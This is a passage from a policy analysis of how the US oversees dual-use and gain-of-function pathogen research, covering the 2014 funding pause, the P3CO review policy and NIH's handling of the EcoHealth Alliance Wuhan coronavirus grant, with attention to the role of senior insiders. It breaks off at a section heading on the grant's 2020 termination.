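# Dual-use research oversight and its limits when senior insiders run the work

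## How governments control dangerous research, and who counts as an insider

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but its results, materials or methods could also cause serious harm. For example, the influenza virus changes from year to year, and vaccine makers want to know which changes would make the current vaccine useless. Knowing this helps them prepare the next vaccine, but it would also tell someone planning an attack which changes to look for. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, observes that the underlying science is the same whatever the user intends. A government that wants the vaccine therefore cannot simply forbid the work. It has to decide which projects are too dangerous, and it usually has to rely on what the people who want to carry them out say about them.

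Taken literally, the definition would cover much of biology, so governments have looked for a narrower one. US policy in the 2010s singled out "dual use research of concern", meaning work that "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield something that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or national security. According to the National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), the proceedings of an international workshop, the policy applied to 15 named agents and toxins and to seven kinds of experiment. The principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, was responsible for first noticing that it fell under the policy, and an institutional committee became involved afterwards.

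The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes American oversight as a mixture of federal law, guidance and self-governance, with no overarching law that carries enforceable penalties beyond the rules for a list of especially dangerous pathogens. No single international institution has the mandate to oversee dual-use biotechnology either. Governments instead use several instruments, which overlap in some areas and leave gaps in others.

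### Five instruments and what each one misses

Funding conditions are the easiest controls to introduce, since a government can attach terms to its own money without passing a law. They bind the institutions and investigators who take that money. They are triggered by an application or an award, and the applicant describes the work. The penalties are mainly financial. The agency can suspend or end the grant, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lets it bar an offender from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Other countries also use funding conditions. At the time of the National Academies workshop, Britain's three largest funders of life-science research, one of them a private foundation, required applicants to consider how others might misuse their results.

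Work that needs no public money can escape such conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of human-pathogen research in the United States is done in the private sector. The U.S. Government policy covers some of this research, because an institution that takes federal life-science money must also report dangerous projects it funds in other ways. The policy only encourages companies with no federal funding to adopt equivalent procedures, and its drafters concede in a footnote that stopping dangerous work at all American organisations would take further legislation. Participants in the 2018 workshop disagreed about how much this matters. One worried that company research may stay invisible until a patent appears, while others answered that many firms had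 adopted controls voluntarily.

Licensing requirements apply to anyone who wants to hold, use or transfer a listed pathogen or toxin, including private companies, regardless of who funds the work. Among the federal research controls that Batalis reviews, only the select agent programme, which registers holders of listed pathogens and toxins, applies whether or not the work is federally funded. Facilities supply information when they register, officials can inspect what they hold, and unlawful possession can lead to prosecution.

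The main weakness of licensing is that it covers only listed agents, and lists go out of date. The 15 agents in the dual-use policy of the 2010s included no coronavirus, although SARS had spread internationally in 2003. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on an October 2024 workshop where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed a new US policy that President Trump later rescinded. One participant wanted a list for guidance but feared that everything outside it would become "automatically okay". The alternative is to define dangerous work by its likely outcome, as the United States did in July 2026. This covers new agents but involves more guesswork, because someone must predict what an experiment will produce.

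Export controls apply to people who send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, and in some cases to people who share that knowledge with foreign nationals at home. Exporters generally have to work out for themselves whether an item is listed and, if it is, apply for a licence. Those who get it wrong risk fines, the loss of export rights and, for wilful violations, prison. In the National Academies account, export controls appear in the last phase of the research life cycle, when results turn into products. By then the dangerous knowledge may already exist. Export officials may never review an experiment whose materials and staff stay in one country, and the controls generally do not cover openly published findings.

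Under institutional review, a committee at the institution where the work happens reviews investigators' research plans. Investigators must comply, usually because a funder requires it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, requires institutions it supports to register a biosafety committee if they work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, which is DNA or RNA joined or made in the laboratory. The committee assesses the risk and sets containment requirements before the work begins. It can withhold approval, and an institution that ignores the rules puts its NIH funding at risk. Institutions must report significant violations within 30 days (NIH, 2026). The current rules don't cover work with unmodified pathogens, but a draft policy would. NIH took comments on the draft until 19 October 2026.

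Committee members rely on the investigator's description of an experiment, often in a speciality that none of them shares. Widening the scope of review does not solve this larger problem. News of laboratory incidents may not travel far either, because no single repository collects the reports and some of the data never leave the institution, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Criminal law applies to all researchers, whether or not they have a grant, and can carry a long prison sentence. For biological agents, it draws on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing or holding agents in types and quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" and requires states to pass matching laws. Whether work is criminal depends largely on its purpose, and a scientist testing a vaccine against a dangerous strain may do some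 of the same lab work as one preparing a weapon. Prosecutors seldom learn of the purpose until a colleague reports it or harm has occurred. The treaty has no formal mechanism for verifying compliance and, according to the National Academies proceedings, gives little clarity about which defensive research is acceptable.

### Insiders and senior insiders

An insider is a person with authorised access to a programme's materials, money, records or decisions. The term does not imply wrongdoing, and it covers both a technician with a freezer key and an accountant who pays the invoices. A senior insider has the rank to classify a project, approve it, direct its money or control what superiors and outsiders learn about it. Examples include principal investigators, university officials who certify grant applications and agency directors who decide which proposals go to outside review. Locks and background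 checks guard against a technician stealing a vial, but they do little to constrain someone who can decide, often lawfully, whether a rule applies.

Rank also matters because oversight often requires a junior employee to correct a senior one. Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey (2022), in *Rank Has Its Privileges*, studied ordinary laboratory safety at a large American research university, where inspectors recorded 5,057 violations in 236 laboratories between 2006 and 2010. Laboratories under tenured professors had about 2.9 more violations than those under untenured colleagues, against an average of 6.6, after the researchers controlled for laboratory size, publications, department and personal characteristics. When they also controlled for research funding, the tenure effect disappeared and better-funded laboratories had more violations, so funding seems to have been a better predictor than rank.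 There was weaker evidence, significant only at the 10% level, that a laboratory's violations increased as its own funding grew.

In 105 interviews, the university's safety staff described senior scientists who were often absent, left safety to subordinates and denied that the regulations were relevant to them. The violations ranged from untidy benches to faulty fume hoods, and none involved dual-use review. But a committee that has to question a well-funded virologist's account of a virus is in much the same position as an inspector asking a well-funded chemist to wear a lab coat, and it has less evidence to rely on.

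### One proposal, from the laboratory to the agency

A virologist at an American university might want to learn why a virus of farm animals infects some species but not others. The work would involve modified versions of the virus and would come under the U.S. Government policy of July 2026, which gives institutions until January 2027 to put the necessary committees and officials in place.

Before submitting a proposal, the virologist must judge whether the work could produce one of the dangerous outcomes in the policy, with serious consequences for society, and must sign a written statement of the answer, called an attestation. The test is whether people with relevant expertise would expect such an outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The virologist may be the leading expert on this virus, and is predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has done. If the answer is yes, a university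 review committee of at least five members joins in an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The policy does not require the committee to see the proposal if the answer is no.

The university must still attest that the virologist has answered correctly, and a designated official must certify that the application is accurate and truthful. The outcome depends on how carefully the official checks. A cautious official might call a second virologist or send the file to the committee anyway, while one with many applications and a deadline might read the summary and sign. The policy forbids conflicts of interest among committee members but has no matching rule for the certifying official, whose employer gains if the grant is awarded.

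Staff at the funding agency review the attestation on every proposal being considered for funding, and they can reject a "no". They work mainly from the application, so an officer with doubts must find grounds for them in text the virologist wrote. If the officer accepts the "no", the proposal goes to a funding decision without independent review. If the officer rejects it, the university committee and the virologist prepare a full risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. A single government-wide review body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if possible, and the agency makes the final decision.

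As a backstop, the review body may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. That would leave at least three in four unaudited, and the policy sets no minimum. The body must also publish an annual report on its recommendations, but the report would leave out any proposal that never reached it. Earlier reviews were not much easier for outsiders to follow. In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the health department make key information about its risk reviews public. GAO recorded that the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

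Suppose the agency funds the project, and a year later the modified virus behaves in a way that nobody forecast. If the work may now meet the definition of dangerous research, the virologist must stop at once and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. This rule works only if someone in the laboratory recognises that the result may meet the definition, and that person may be a student whose career depends on the virologist. The annual committee check covers only projects that the review body has already examined. For a project submitted as not dangerous, the policy relies on the virologist's continuing self-evaluation and whatever monitoring the university arranges.

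### Four kinds of conduct

When a "no" turns out to be wrong, the form does not show why the virologist gave it. The virologist may have read the literature and made an honest but mistaken forecast. That is lawful discretion, in which a person makes a decision that a rule leaves to them, in good faith and within the rule's limits. Officials also have discretion; agency heads, for example, may request a faster review for work that a declared health emergency requires. Such a decision breaks no rule, even if critics think it unwise.

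Using an ambiguous rule is different, because the person picks the reading that suits the project from several that the words allow. The phrase "reasonably anticipated" makes this easy. In January 2023 GAO found that a health-department framework built on the phrase "allows for subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. The biosafety staff whom Gillum and colleagues convened expected two institutions to reach different conclusions from the same text, and one staff member predicted that investigators would "become wordsmiths". A favourable description stays within the rule, even if it defeats the rule's purpose, as long as it is truthful and includes every fact the form asks for.

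Negligence is failing to take the care that a rule or job demands, without any intent to deceive. Basbug and colleagues open with a case from the University of California, Los Angeles, where Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician, died of burns after a chemical fire in Patrick Harran's laboratory in December 2008. Two months earlier, university inspectors had told Harran that laboratory members were not wearing legally required lab coats. The problems continued, and the inspectors did not follow up. State investigators concluded that Harran "simply disregarded the open and obvious dangers", and prosecutors brought four felony counts against Harran and the university. Both cases ended in agreements with prosecutors, without a conviction. The warning failed without any need for concealment, since Harran and the university both had it in writing and could have acted on it.

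Concealment is deliberate when a virologist knows that the true answer on an attestation is yes and writes no, or knowingly withholds a result that the agency has a right to see. Under the U.S. Government policy, "deliberate issuance of false negative attestation" is grounds for losing federal research money, and a knowingly false statement to a federal agency can also be a crime. Proving that concealment was deliberate takes evidence of what the person knew at the time, such as a notebook entry or a message to a colleague that contradicts the form, because a wrong answer could also be a mistake.

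## The 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on viruses. The agencies that funded these experiments decided which ones the pause covered, and most of the decisions fell to NIH. Over the next three years NIH let about half of the paused projects go ahead, and it concluded that the pause did not cover a proposal for coronavirus work in Wuhan. The dispute that led to the pause had begun with two studies of bird flu.

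### Two bird flu papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, and most of those who catch it have handled infected birds. About half of confirmed human cases have been fatal, although doctors probably miss many mild ones. In 2011 virologists disagreed about whether the virus could evolve to spread efficiently among mammals. Two NIH-funded virologists, Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, each produced an altered version that spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do.

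Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" (quoted in Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*), but it may have been less dangerous than that. The physician Céline Gounder (2026) points out in *Fauci hearing fact-check* that none of the ferrets that caught it through the air died. Nobody knows how it would behave in people.

The studies were meant to tell surveillance laboratories which changes to watch for in wild viruses. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, told Undark that researchers now look for such changes in new H5N1 viruses and prioritize those that have them for vaccine development. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, doubted that changes found in the laboratory would arise in nature, and said the studies had produced nothing new that could help develop countermeasures for people.

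Before the papers appeared, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether journals should publish them. The board at first advised unanimously that journals report the finding but omit the exact mutations, according to David Relman, a microbiologist then on the board, whose account appears in The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. The health department then called the board to a closed session on 29 and 30 March 2012 to review revised manuscripts (NSABB, 2012). This time the board voted for publication, with Relman among the dissenters. Meanwhile, the Dutch government was insisting on an export licence for Fouchier's paper.

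Francis Collins, the director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute that had funded the studies, argued for publication at a meeting with the board in early 2012. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* describes the meeting from the perspective of Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board who found the public-health case compelling and worried afterwards about what might go wrong. Collins and Fauci were senior insiders with a stake in the outcome, which they had not hidden. They had defended the research in a *Washington Post* article in December 2011, where they conceded that weighing benefits against risks was "not simple". Fauci also supported the voluntary halt that flu researchers began in January 2012, which lasted about a year.

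The two studies were not labeled "gain-of-function" until late 2012, when NIH used the term in a draft funding policy. Taken literally, gain-of-function research is any work that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and biologists do it routinely, for example when developing vaccines. Only a small part of it could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, called the label "a terrible, terrible term" that somebody had created "just to pick something". The 2014 pause nevertheless had the term in its title.

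### The wording of the pause and its exceptions

The immediate cause of the pause was a run of accidents in the summer of 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were potentially exposed to live anthrax, workers found forgotten smallpox vials on the NIH campus, and news broke that CDC had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they weakened the claim that the best laboratories did not make such mistakes. In July, Lipsitch and about twenty others met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits before gain-of-function experiments went ahead. Hundreds of scientists signed their statement, and hundreds signed a rival one expressing confidence in existing safety standards.

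On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new funding for work that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them by the respiratory route. Researchers could still test naturally occurring forms of these viruses unless they could reasonably expect the tests to make them more harmful or transmissible. SARS, a coronavirus that emerged in China in 2002, killed nearly 800 people. MERS, a coronavirus first identified in the Middle East, kills about 35% of the people known to have caught it.

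To apply this sentence, an official had to decide whether the virus was of a listed kind and whether anyone could reasonably expect the experiment to enhance it. In answers to common questions that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that "influenza" meant any influenza virus, including mild strains. It did not explain whether "SARS" meant only the virus from the earlier outbreak or also the bat viruses related to it. Readers also disagreed about the enhancement test. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* described the pause as covering projects in which enhancement was "the intent of the research", which is a narrower test because a scientist can expect a result without wanting it.

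NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. It sent letters about them to 14 institutions and asked the principal investigators to assess whether the pause applied to their own work. After discussions about the details of each experiment, the funding agency decided the unclear cases. Work under contract stopped. The pause was voluntary for research under existing grants, so the government's leverage over those projects was their future funding.

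An agency could also grant an exception for work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The investigator applied to the programme officer who handled the award. If staff thought the case might qualify, they passed it to the head of the funding agency, who decided in writing. The published procedure gave no role to anyone outside the agency, so for an NIH grant the decision rested with Collins, whose agency had already decided to fund the work.

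When the pause ended in December 2017, Collins told reporters that it had stopped 21 proposed studies and that 10 of them had later received money through case-by-case exemptions. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported these figures, which are hard to reconcile with other counts. Gounder cites a later statement by the Congressional Research Service that it could not determine with certainty which of 36 initial projects NIH had ultimately paused. The government had planned to finish its review in less than a year, but the pause lasted more than three years.

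### The Wuhan proposal

EcoHealth Alliance was a New York non-profit that studied diseases passing from animals to people. Its president, Peter Daszak, led a five-year, $3.1 million NIH project on bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology as a sub-award. In a May 2016 progress report, EcoHealth told NIH that its Chinese partners had already built two hybrid viruses, or chimeras, from different SARS-like bat viruses. It proposed to test whether these chimeras could infect cells and mice carrying human genes, and to make and test further chimeras related to MERS.

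Erik Stemmy, the NIH programme officer, and Jenny Greer, who managed the grant's finances for NIH, wrote to EcoHealth that the experiments "appear to involve research covered under the pause". They gave the organisation 15 days to send more information, warned that NIH would withhold the next round of funding until it arrived, and asked how EcoHealth could pursue its aims without the risky experiments. This account comes from The Intercept's *NIH Officials Worked With EcoHealth Alliance to Evade Restrictions on Coronavirus Experiments* (2021), which relied on notes by congressional staff. NIH had let the staff read printed copies of the correspondence but had not made it public.

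Daszak replied on 8 June. He disclosed that the Wuhan laboratory had made the two hybrids in September 2015, during the pause, and explained that the researchers thought the pause did not apply because the viruses were SARS-like, not SARS itself. This argument relied on which viruses the pause listed and could not easily cover the MERS work, which would use parts of MERS itself, so he also argued about the expected effects of the experiments. The virus underlying the SARS-like hybrids had "never been demonstrated to infect humans", he wrote, and an earlier study of a related combination suggested that the new hybrids should not be more harmful to animals. He thought it "highly unlikely" that the MERS hybrids would cause disease, because they would differ so much from the known strain.

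Daszak's letter left out some evidence against his case. It cited a paper published three months earlier but did not mention the paper's conclusion that bat viruses of this group could infect people directly and might spread among them to a limited extent. It also did not mention that one hybrid contained a gene from a bat virus that, as Daszak had told *Nature* the year before, recent findings had made "a clear and present danger". U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* compares the letter with both statements. NIH staff could have looked up both, so the omissions are weak evidence of deception, but they do show why an applicant's summary of the literature is a poor basis for a decision about the applicant's funding.

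Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, sees a contradiction in the argument. EcoHealth had justified its research by saying that bat viruses of this kind might cause a pandemic, and then told NIH that hybrids made from them needed no special control. Daszak's position is more consistent than that, because the pause applied only to research expected to make a virus worse than it already was. He could hold that a bat virus might be dangerous enough to study and that a hybrid of two such viruses was no more dangerous than either. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the NIH decision make a similar point about the published work. Both the original virus and the modified ones could infect human cells, so on this view the researchers had added no new ability. Still, nobody had tested these hybrids in animals, and Bloom's objection was a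 good reason for NIH to seek a second opinion on whether they would be more dangerous.

As a safeguard, Daszak also proposed that if any hybrid grew more than ten times better than the virus it came from, the researchers would stop experiments with it and tell their programme officer. On 7 July Greer and Stemmy accepted his arguments and his condition. They wrote that the hybrids were "not reasonably anticipated" to be more harmful or transmissible, and NIH put wording very close to Daszak's into the terms of the grant. Daszak answered that EcoHealth was "very happy to hear our Gain of Function spending pause has been lifted".

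The pause was meant to prevent an enhanced virus from being made with federal money, but the condition was a stop-and-report rule, which takes effect only once a laboratory has made one. The rule also depended on people with an interest in continuing the work. Scientists in Wuhan had to measure the growth, recognise what it meant and tell Daszak, who then had to tell NIH. The rule's key sentence did not specify how or when to measure growth, and NIH and EcoHealth later disagreed about whether an experiment had breached it.

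In 2021 an NIH spokesperson said the agency had added the tenfold limit "out of an abundance of caution", and Lawrence Tabak, its principal deputy director, described it to Congress as "an additional layer of oversight". Neither mentioned that the grantee had proposed it, so members of Congress could reasonably have taken Tabak's words to mean that NIH had designed it. Regulators often accept safeguards that applicants suggest, and this one was better than having no limit.

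Virologists on both sides of the argument accept that these hybrids could not have been the source of COVID-19, because they are too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2.

### What NIH staff asked one another

More of the internal discussion became public in September 2025, when U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning group that had sued NIH for records, published emails from the committee that advised on whether projects fell under the pause. The committee's members were scientists, and several were managers in Fauci's institute. On 30 June 2016, Stemmy summarised the proposal for more than a dozen members, passed on Daszak's assurances and asked for "any concerns".

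Stemmy had already noticed that Daszak's letter named a biosafety committee at the University of North Carolina as the overseer, even though the experiments would happen in Wuhan. Daszak called this a clerical error and said that the Wuhan institute's own committee would oversee them.

Linda Lambert, who led the institute's respiratory diseases branch, replied five days later, after a reminder. She agreed that the SARS-like hybrids were "technically not covered by the pause". She thought any potential for gain-of-function lay in the MERS work, but said Daszak had "all the right stoppages in place". Three colleagues then wrote that they agreed or had no concerns.

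One of the three, Irene Glowinski, a deputy director in the institute, had second thoughts the next day and asked whether any of the money was going to China. Stemmy told her most of it was, and put the Wuhan laboratory's share at about $160,000 a year. According to Gounder, the health department's inspector general later traced about $800,000 over five years to two Chinese institutions, or 21% of the award. Stemmy may have been counting other spending in China, but the emails do not explain the difference.

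After the approval letter had gone out, Glowinski asked whether NIH needed to approve the Wuhan laboratory's high-containment facilities. Stemmy replied that the institute was a major virology centre and a partner of the World Health Organization. Glowinski's question led to another about the select agent rules, which listed SARS as a restricted pathogen. Dennis Dixon, another branch chief, said he might need to check with the select agent programme if the hybrids combined SARS with another virus. Stemmy explained that some contained a single SARS gene. Dixon replied that if it was only one gene and did not by itself cause the disease, the work "should be OK". Nobody consulted the select agent programme. In 2023 the government changed its rules so that some SARS-like hybrids count as select agents.

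The published emails do not establish that Lambert's reading of the pause was a "deliberate misrepresentation," as charged by Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University molecular biologist and long-standing critic of this research. Lambert gave her view openly to colleagues, who could have disagreed, and none of the messages that U.S. Right to Know quotes comes from an official who still believed the pause applied when the letter went out. The emails are better evidence that the review was weak. Several committee members answered in a single line, and the committee relied on the grantee for its account of both the science and the safeguards. Steve Massey, a bioinformatics professor at the University of Puerto Rico, thinks the members lacked the background to challenge Daszak's claims. Glowinski and Dixon asked sensible questions without that background, but they did not put them to anyone outside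 NIH.

### How P3CO worked

The pause was always meant to lead to a permanent policy. In May 2016 an NSABB working group proposed singling out "gain-of-function research of concern", limited to work that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft of the working group's report, also suggested an extra review before funding, an outside advisory body designed for transparency, and oversight of all such work in the United States, whoever funded it.

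The White House science office issued guidance along some of these lines in January 2017, and the health department published its own version on 19 December that year, the day NIH lifted the pause. The new rule, called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), no longer used the term "gain-of-function". It applied only to research that the health department funded, and no other department set up its own review process.

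P3CO's definition was narrower than the pause's in one important respect. The pause could cover a respiratory virus that became more harmful or more transmissible in any mammal. Under P3CO, the pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely among people and to cause serious illness or death. Someone also had to have enhanced it, so naturally occurring viruses never counted, however dangerous. Surveillance and vaccine production were exempt. But P3CO was not limited to three named viruses, as the pause had been.

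Scientific reviewers first judged whether a proposal deserved funding. Staff at the funding agency then decided whether they could reasonably anticipate that the work would "create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen of this kind. If not, the proposal continued through the normal process without going to the department's reviewers.

If staff referred the proposal, a health department committee whose members were not publicly named examined it. The committee asked whether the science was sound, whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, and whether the possible benefits justified the risks. Applicants also had to persuade the committee that no safer method would answer the same question equally well. Lipsitch considered this condition a loophole, because only a dangerous experiment can answer some questions about dangerous viruses. The committee then sent a recommendation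 to the funding agency. The agency did not have to follow it, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

By January 2023 the committee had reviewed three proposals, all from NIH. Gounder, citing GAO, gives a final total of four in about seven and a half years. Three of the four went ahead with changes, and one received no funding.

The review process was demanding for the few scientists it reached. One researcher, who spoke to Undark anonymously, applied to NIH in February 2022 for money to study mutations in a weakened form of the COVID-19 virus. The team argued that the work did not need the special review, but NIH overruled them. Officials requested extensive safety documentation but supplied no template. The team submitted its materials in January 2024 and learned in July that the committee had rejected the proposal, partly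 because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. NIH staff evidently could enforce the rule against a grantee's wishes, and most of the controversy concerns how rarely they did so.

NIH never referred EcoHealth's grant for P3CO review. In July 2018 programme officers decided that the mouse experiments, which had already taken place, did not need review as long as EcoHealth gave immediate notice in the circumstances it had itself specified in 2016 to satisfy the earlier funding pause. An NIH representative later said that the grant did not involve enhancing the viruses and so did not meet the policy's definition, adding that "otherwise we would need to submit everything". Village News (2021) printed this reply beside Ebright's charge that NIH leaders had "systematically nullified" P3CO by failing to send proposals forward.

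Staff referred four proposals, which might be about right if, as Imperiale says, there have been "very, very few examples" of research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. But staff may also have referred so few because they read the definition too narrowly. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), which criticised the vagueness of "reasonably anticipated", could not rule this out, since the department had no assurance that it was seeing every proposal it should. In January 2023 NSABB called the definitions "too narrow" and recommended that moderate transmissibility or moderate virulence should be enough to meet the definition, and that the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work should be removed. Outsiders could have learned more from a sample of the proposals that staff had chosen not to refer than from the four they referred.

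### Who would control the rules

A more serious accusation is that NIH's leaders shaped P3CO to keep decisions within their own department. In autumn 2025 the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, cited an unnamed former NIH insider who said that in the summer of 2016 the White House science office and the National Security Council wanted a panel to test each project against a strict checklist: whether it had an obvious public health benefit, whether a safer alternative existed and whether it was ethically justified. The White House would have had the final say. The source said that NIH's policy office proposed a rival plan that kept control within the health department, and that Collins, Fauci and Tabak lobbied other agencies not to support the stricter plan.

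The article also cites a 2021 *Washington Post* investigation, which reported that Collins and Fauci had removed the review committee's power to block projects. In *Gain-of-Disfunction?*, Diamond (2021) summarised the *Post*'s article as a story of great risks and too little transparency.

Parts of this fit the public record. The committee's recommendations were advisory, its membership was secret, and the funding agency kept the final decision. Collins told reporters in 2017 that the new policy was "just a way of regularizing the process" and no "particularly significant change". But the claim about lobbying rests on one anonymous source in a partisan outlet, and the published documents can be explained without it. The White House science office itself recommended review by individual departments in its January 2017 guidance. The office may have given way to pressure from NIH, or its officials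 may have decided that departments with virologists on staff were better placed to judge.

Gounder traces the narrow definition to NSABB's recommendation and the White House process that followed, not to NIH. If NIH's leaders did lobby for a weaker policy, that would normally be lawful, since agencies routinely argue with the White House over rules that affect them. It would still matter for oversight, because the officials who ran the research would have helped decide how far anyone else could overrule them.

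Later testimony has not resolved the question. In May 2021 Fauci told the Senate that NIH "has not ever and does not now fund gain-of-function research" at the Wuhan institute. This is defensible if the term means what P3CO covered and NIH's forecast was reasonable, but wrong if the term has its ordinary scientific meaning. Critics point out that Daszak wrote of a "Gain of Function spending pause" in 2016, but he was using the policy's name and was not necessarily admitting that the experiments were gain-of-function. When Fauci appeared before a Senate committee under subpoena on 29 July 2026, he declined to answer more than a hundred times and invoked the constitutional right against self-incrimination, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams, but his refusals are not evidence of what happened in 2016.

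### The case for a narrow reading

NIH officials had good reasons not to read the pause as broadly as its words allowed. Kanta Subbarao, an NIH scientist and one of the first people to object to the pause, told NSABB in October 2014 that it would end her attempt to develop a small-animal model of MERS. The disease was still spreading, and researchers had no rodents in which to test drugs against it. Her group had solved the same problem for SARS with a form of the virus that made mice sicker. Such work plainly increased the harm to a mammal, so the wording covered it even though its purpose was to find treatments. "I have concerns about whether that's the wisest thing to do," she said, in remarks carried by KBIA (2014).

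Flu researchers had similar complaints. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, had to suspend all laboratory work on seasonal flu, though he had not proposed creating a new virus. He suspected grant reviewers had misunderstood the project. Christopher Brooke at the University of Illinois lost several months of work on a strain he described as low-risk. Kawaoka, who already had government approval for further H5N1 studies, told NPR (2014) that repeated pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs, and that no new rule would satisfy "critics who call for 'zero risk.'" Under the official guidance, flu surveillance was to continue only if it did not involve strengthening natural viruses, but scientists could not always predict how an official would judge their work.

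These drawbacks justify having exemptions, and perhaps most of the ten that NIH granted, but they are a weaker defence of its decision on the Wuhan work. NIH staff found that the pause did not apply to that work, and a programme officer and a grants manager could sign the letter saying so themselves. Exempting the work as urgently necessary would have required the NIH director to give a reason in writing.

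The argument from honest disagreement is stronger. Informed scientists had been divided since the H5N1 papers, and NSABB had reversed its advice on them within months. Jeffery Taubenberger, who became acting head of Fauci's former institute, said in 2025 that "very reasonable, very well-informed people could fall on opposite sides of the line". The committee's members may well have thought the Wuhan hybrids were unlikely to be enhanced, which was a tenable forecast given the information in Daszak's letter. It was wrong for at least one hybrid, which grew far better than its parent virus in mice with human genes. That alone does not make the forecast unreasonable, because nobody had the result in 2016.

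Such disagreement is also a reason to involve someone with no stake in the grant. In 2016, NIH could have consulted the select agent programme or coronavirus specialists who did not work with EcoHealth. Pekosz's experience suggests that independent advice would have protected researchers too. Officials working from short descriptions stopped a seasonal flu project that may have posed little danger, and less than two years later they approved the Wuhan hybrids based on a letter from the grantee.

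## The EcoHealth Alliance grant after the award

The tenfold growth limit on the Wuhan hybrids could protect people only if EcoHealth reported any breach promptly. In August 2021, NIH received a report from EcoHealth that was almost two years late. It included a result that NIH staff thought EcoHealth should have reported immediately. By then David Morens, a senior adviser in the NIH institute that had awarded the grant, was using private email to help EcoHealth with its letters to NIH. He admitted this five years later.

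### What each link could demand of the next

NIH's agreement was with EcoHealth. The terms appear in the *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), which sets out the case against EcoHealth made by NIH's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). EcoHealth was responsible to NIH for the whole project, including its partners' spending and the reports NIH required. It had to do a substantive part of the research itself and could not simply pass money along. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, which had a sub-award, also had to meet NIH's conditions, including American biosafety standards.

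NIH had a legal right to see the relevant records of both EcoHealth and the Wuhan institute. But it had no contract with the institute and no authority in China, so it sent its requests through EcoHealth. EcoHealth could demand documents under its own agreement with the institute and stop payments if it did not receive them. Neither NIH nor EcoHealth could send an inspector into the laboratory without the consent of the institute and probably the Chinese government.

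*The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) covers three NIH awards to EcoHealth worth about $8.0 million. EcoHealth had passed $1.8 million of this to eight other organisations, including the Wuhan institute. The auditors found that NIH and EcoHealth both had monitoring procedures but had failed to follow some of them. The Wuhan institute cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years and stopped only after the COVID-19 outbreak, so its lack of cooperation does not explain the earlier lapses.

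NIH had similar trouble with foreign institutions that it funded directly. Another audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required*, concerned missing audit reports from foreign grant recipients, a group of 224 organisations that received about $257 million in fiscal year 2022. NIH often lacked basic financial paperwork from its own grantees, so it was unlikely to do better with a laboratory that it funded through one of them.

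### Changes to the tenfold condition

NIH wrote the tenfold condition into the grant in November 2016, left it out of the next year's award notice by mistake, and restored it in June 2018 in a weaker form. Under the new version, EcoHealth no longer had to stop experiments with a hybrid that exceeded the limit, but it had to give immediate notice, and further research might need P3CO review. The new version also compared a hybrid's growth with that of naturally occurring ("wild type") strains instead of the strain the laboratory had built it from.

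HHS holds that the condition applied throughout. EcoHealth had proposed it, so its omission in 2017 was not permission to ignore it. Still, a laboratory abroad is less likely to follow a rule closely when the funder forgets to restate it.

In July 2019 NIH renewed the grant until June 2024, for work on more distantly related animal viruses. Its staff judged that P3CO did not apply to the new work and dropped the condition. EcoHealth's report on the last year of the original grant was not due until 30 September, so NIH renewed the grant before it had to see those results. EcoHealth missed the deadline, and NIH did not follow up for almost two years.

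### The 2020 termination and reinstatement

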